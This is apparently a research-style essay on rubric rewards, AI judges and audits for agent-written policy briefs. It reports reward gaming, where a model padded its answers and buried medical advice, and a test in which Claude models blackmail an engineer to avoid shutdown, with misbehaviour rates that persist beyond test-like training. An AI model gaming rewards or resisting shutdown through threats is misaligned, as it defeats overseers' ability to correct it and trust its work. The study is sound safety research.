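| Scored each one and added them up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
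| Gave one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Formed groups in which every criterion had to hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |

When a reward adds up the scores for separate criteria, an answer can make up for missing a vital one by meeting easy ones. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Mentioning one more relevant item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model trained on the summed reward replied with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in the text.

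Grouping criteria, so that an answer is rewarded only if it meets all of them, changes which ones are most worth improving. Suppose a group has three criteria, and an answer has a 90% chance of meeting each of two easy ones and a 20% chance of meeting a hard one. If the criteria were instead scored separately and added with equal weights, a one-point increase in any of these percentages would raise the expected reward by the same amount. When all three must be met and the chances are independent, a one-point increase for the hard criterion raises the chance of earning the group's reward by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 points, compared with 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 points for an easy one.

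Neither method restored appropriateness to its level before training, although the untrained model met fewer of the detailed criteria. In science, neither method helped much unless the researchers also rewrote the criteria. In writing tasks, even simply adding up the criteria raised appropriateness by 16 points. So adding them up doesn't always do harm, but it is risky where one decision matters more than everything else, as in a policy brief.

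Some developers change the list of criteria instead. Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some criteria at each training step. The changing rubric is harder for the model to exploit, but this method can't reward a quality that was never on the list. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fell while the total rose. It uses an overall preference between answers to look for missing criteria, which generally produced better answers than simpler ways of combining rewards. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty criteria before training starts.

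The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that checking answers automatically on closed problems and using rubrics for open questions worked better than either method alone.

### Can AI do the judging?

Judging whole pieces of work takes a lot of people's time. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that software teams should stop requiring a person to review every change. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews. As agents write more code, the review queue grows, and busy reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change. People would step in when that agent's confidence was low, and for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

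The criticism of human review is partly fair, since maintainers often merged agents' speed improvements with no sign that anyone had measured them. The case for agents as reviewers is weaker. Monperrus presents no new data and relies partly on how many SWE-bench problems agents solve, but METR found its acceptance gap using that benchmark's own tests. Fixing a bug is also a different skill from noticing that someone else's fix will be hard to maintain.

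Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often AI judges disagreed with a panel of three stronger models about whether medical answers met particular criteria.

| Judge | Agreed with the panel | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The panel can also be wrong, though its judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. All three judges wrongly accepted answers more often than they wrongly rejected them. In training, the judges accepted answers that met only half of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or gave credit for being on the right topic. A weak and a strong judge had a similar mix of these mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

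Training made the mistakes more common with the weak judge: the share of newly accepted medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. An AI reviewer that only approves or blocks finished work may be more reliable than the same model used as a training judge, because agents aren't being trained to win its approval. That advantage would shrink if a developer later trained them to do so.

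Monperrus accepts that a reviewing agent may miss defects and share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that simply averaging several judges' scores in training was no better than using the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges, and leaving out answers on which judges disagreed strongly, worked better than any judge used alone.

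Two AI judges can disagree very often, however. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two recent models, neither shown a rubric, compared science answers from before and after training. One preferred the answers from before training about 1% of the time, and the other about 90%. A rule requiring both to agree would have sent most of these comparisons to a person.

AI reviewers therefore seem best suited to work where a missed fault will soon be noticed and is easy to fix. They can also read everything first and flag the parts a person should check. The department still needs a person to judge the recommendation in the insulation brief, because a mistake there might go unnoticed for years.

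### Training that strengthens internalised concern

When an agent cares about the overall result, it may divert less effort from the qualities at risk, even if no one has named them. Caring can't supply information the agent lacks, but it gives the agent more reason to ask.

Stronger concern also makes extra checks less valuable. Wang and Huang call concern and checks complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, but in their equations the two can be substitutes. Suppose three qualities are each worth 1 and only one is rewarded, with a reward of 3. If λ is 0.5, the principal loses 18% of the possible value, and equal rewards for the other two qualities would recover all of it. If concern is stronger, with λ at 0.1, the loss is only 1%, so extra checks can recover little.

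*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make Anthropic's models behave well in situations their training had not covered. In one of the fictional dilemmas, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
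|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users facing their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice looked much less like the test, yet it worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large. It also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

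Training a model on cases that resemble a test can improve its test results while leaving the problem in place elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI, before the later stages of its training. The two kinds of documents led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in closely related settings, but that effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. OpenAI calls these early negative results and hopes other versions of the method will generalize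 better.

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct such as blackmail, not whether models take care over work that no check requires, such as spending extra time on tenants. Researchers could test for this care by giving models ordinary jobs before and after this kind of training and having experts judge the qualities that no check covers.

The developer pays for the training, so it may cost the department little. The harder part for the department is finding out which models have this concern. It could give several models a set of studies that don't fit the question and see which models point out the mismatch. But a developer could train a model to pass that test, and the result might not apply to other kinds of work.

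### Using the arrangements for the insulation brief

| Arrangement | What the department could do | Loss it addresses | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | Pay a flat fee for the search, not a sum per study | Effort diversion | Perhaps fewer studies |
| Integrator | Have one agent read every piece and order changes | Pieces that don't fit | Repeated reading |
| Final judgement | Ask a housing expert to read the brief | Both | The expert's time |
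| Wider criteria | Require evidence, costs and advice to cover the same households | Both, for faults it names | Someone must foresee the fault |
| Internalised concern | Choose a model that raises problems unprompted | Effort diversion | Hard to verify |

The criterion about households takes one sentence to write, so the department should add it as soon as anyone thinks of the tenants. The department should accept only briefs that meet it, so that agents can't make up for failing it with better formatting. The integrator needs to know why the department wants the brief and to have the authority to order a second search. A flat fee makes sense only if the department has some reason to trust the agent that does the search.

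The expert is probably the most expensive part. Suppose the department orders 50 briefs a year and an expert charges £600 to read one. Reading them all would cost £30,000, and reading ten at random would cost £6,000. If the expert reads ten and notices four out of five cases of careless work, a supplier that cuts corners on a brief has a 16% chance of being caught. If cutting corners saves the supplier £100, any penalty above £625, such as the loss of future orders, would deter it.

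A random sample can therefore discourage effort diversion in all 50 briefs. It helps much less with honest mistakes, because a supplier can't be deterred from leaving in a clash it doesn't know about, and the clash stays in any brief that nobody reads. To catch those mistakes, the department should choose which briefs the expert reads, starting with the ones whose parts depend most on each other.
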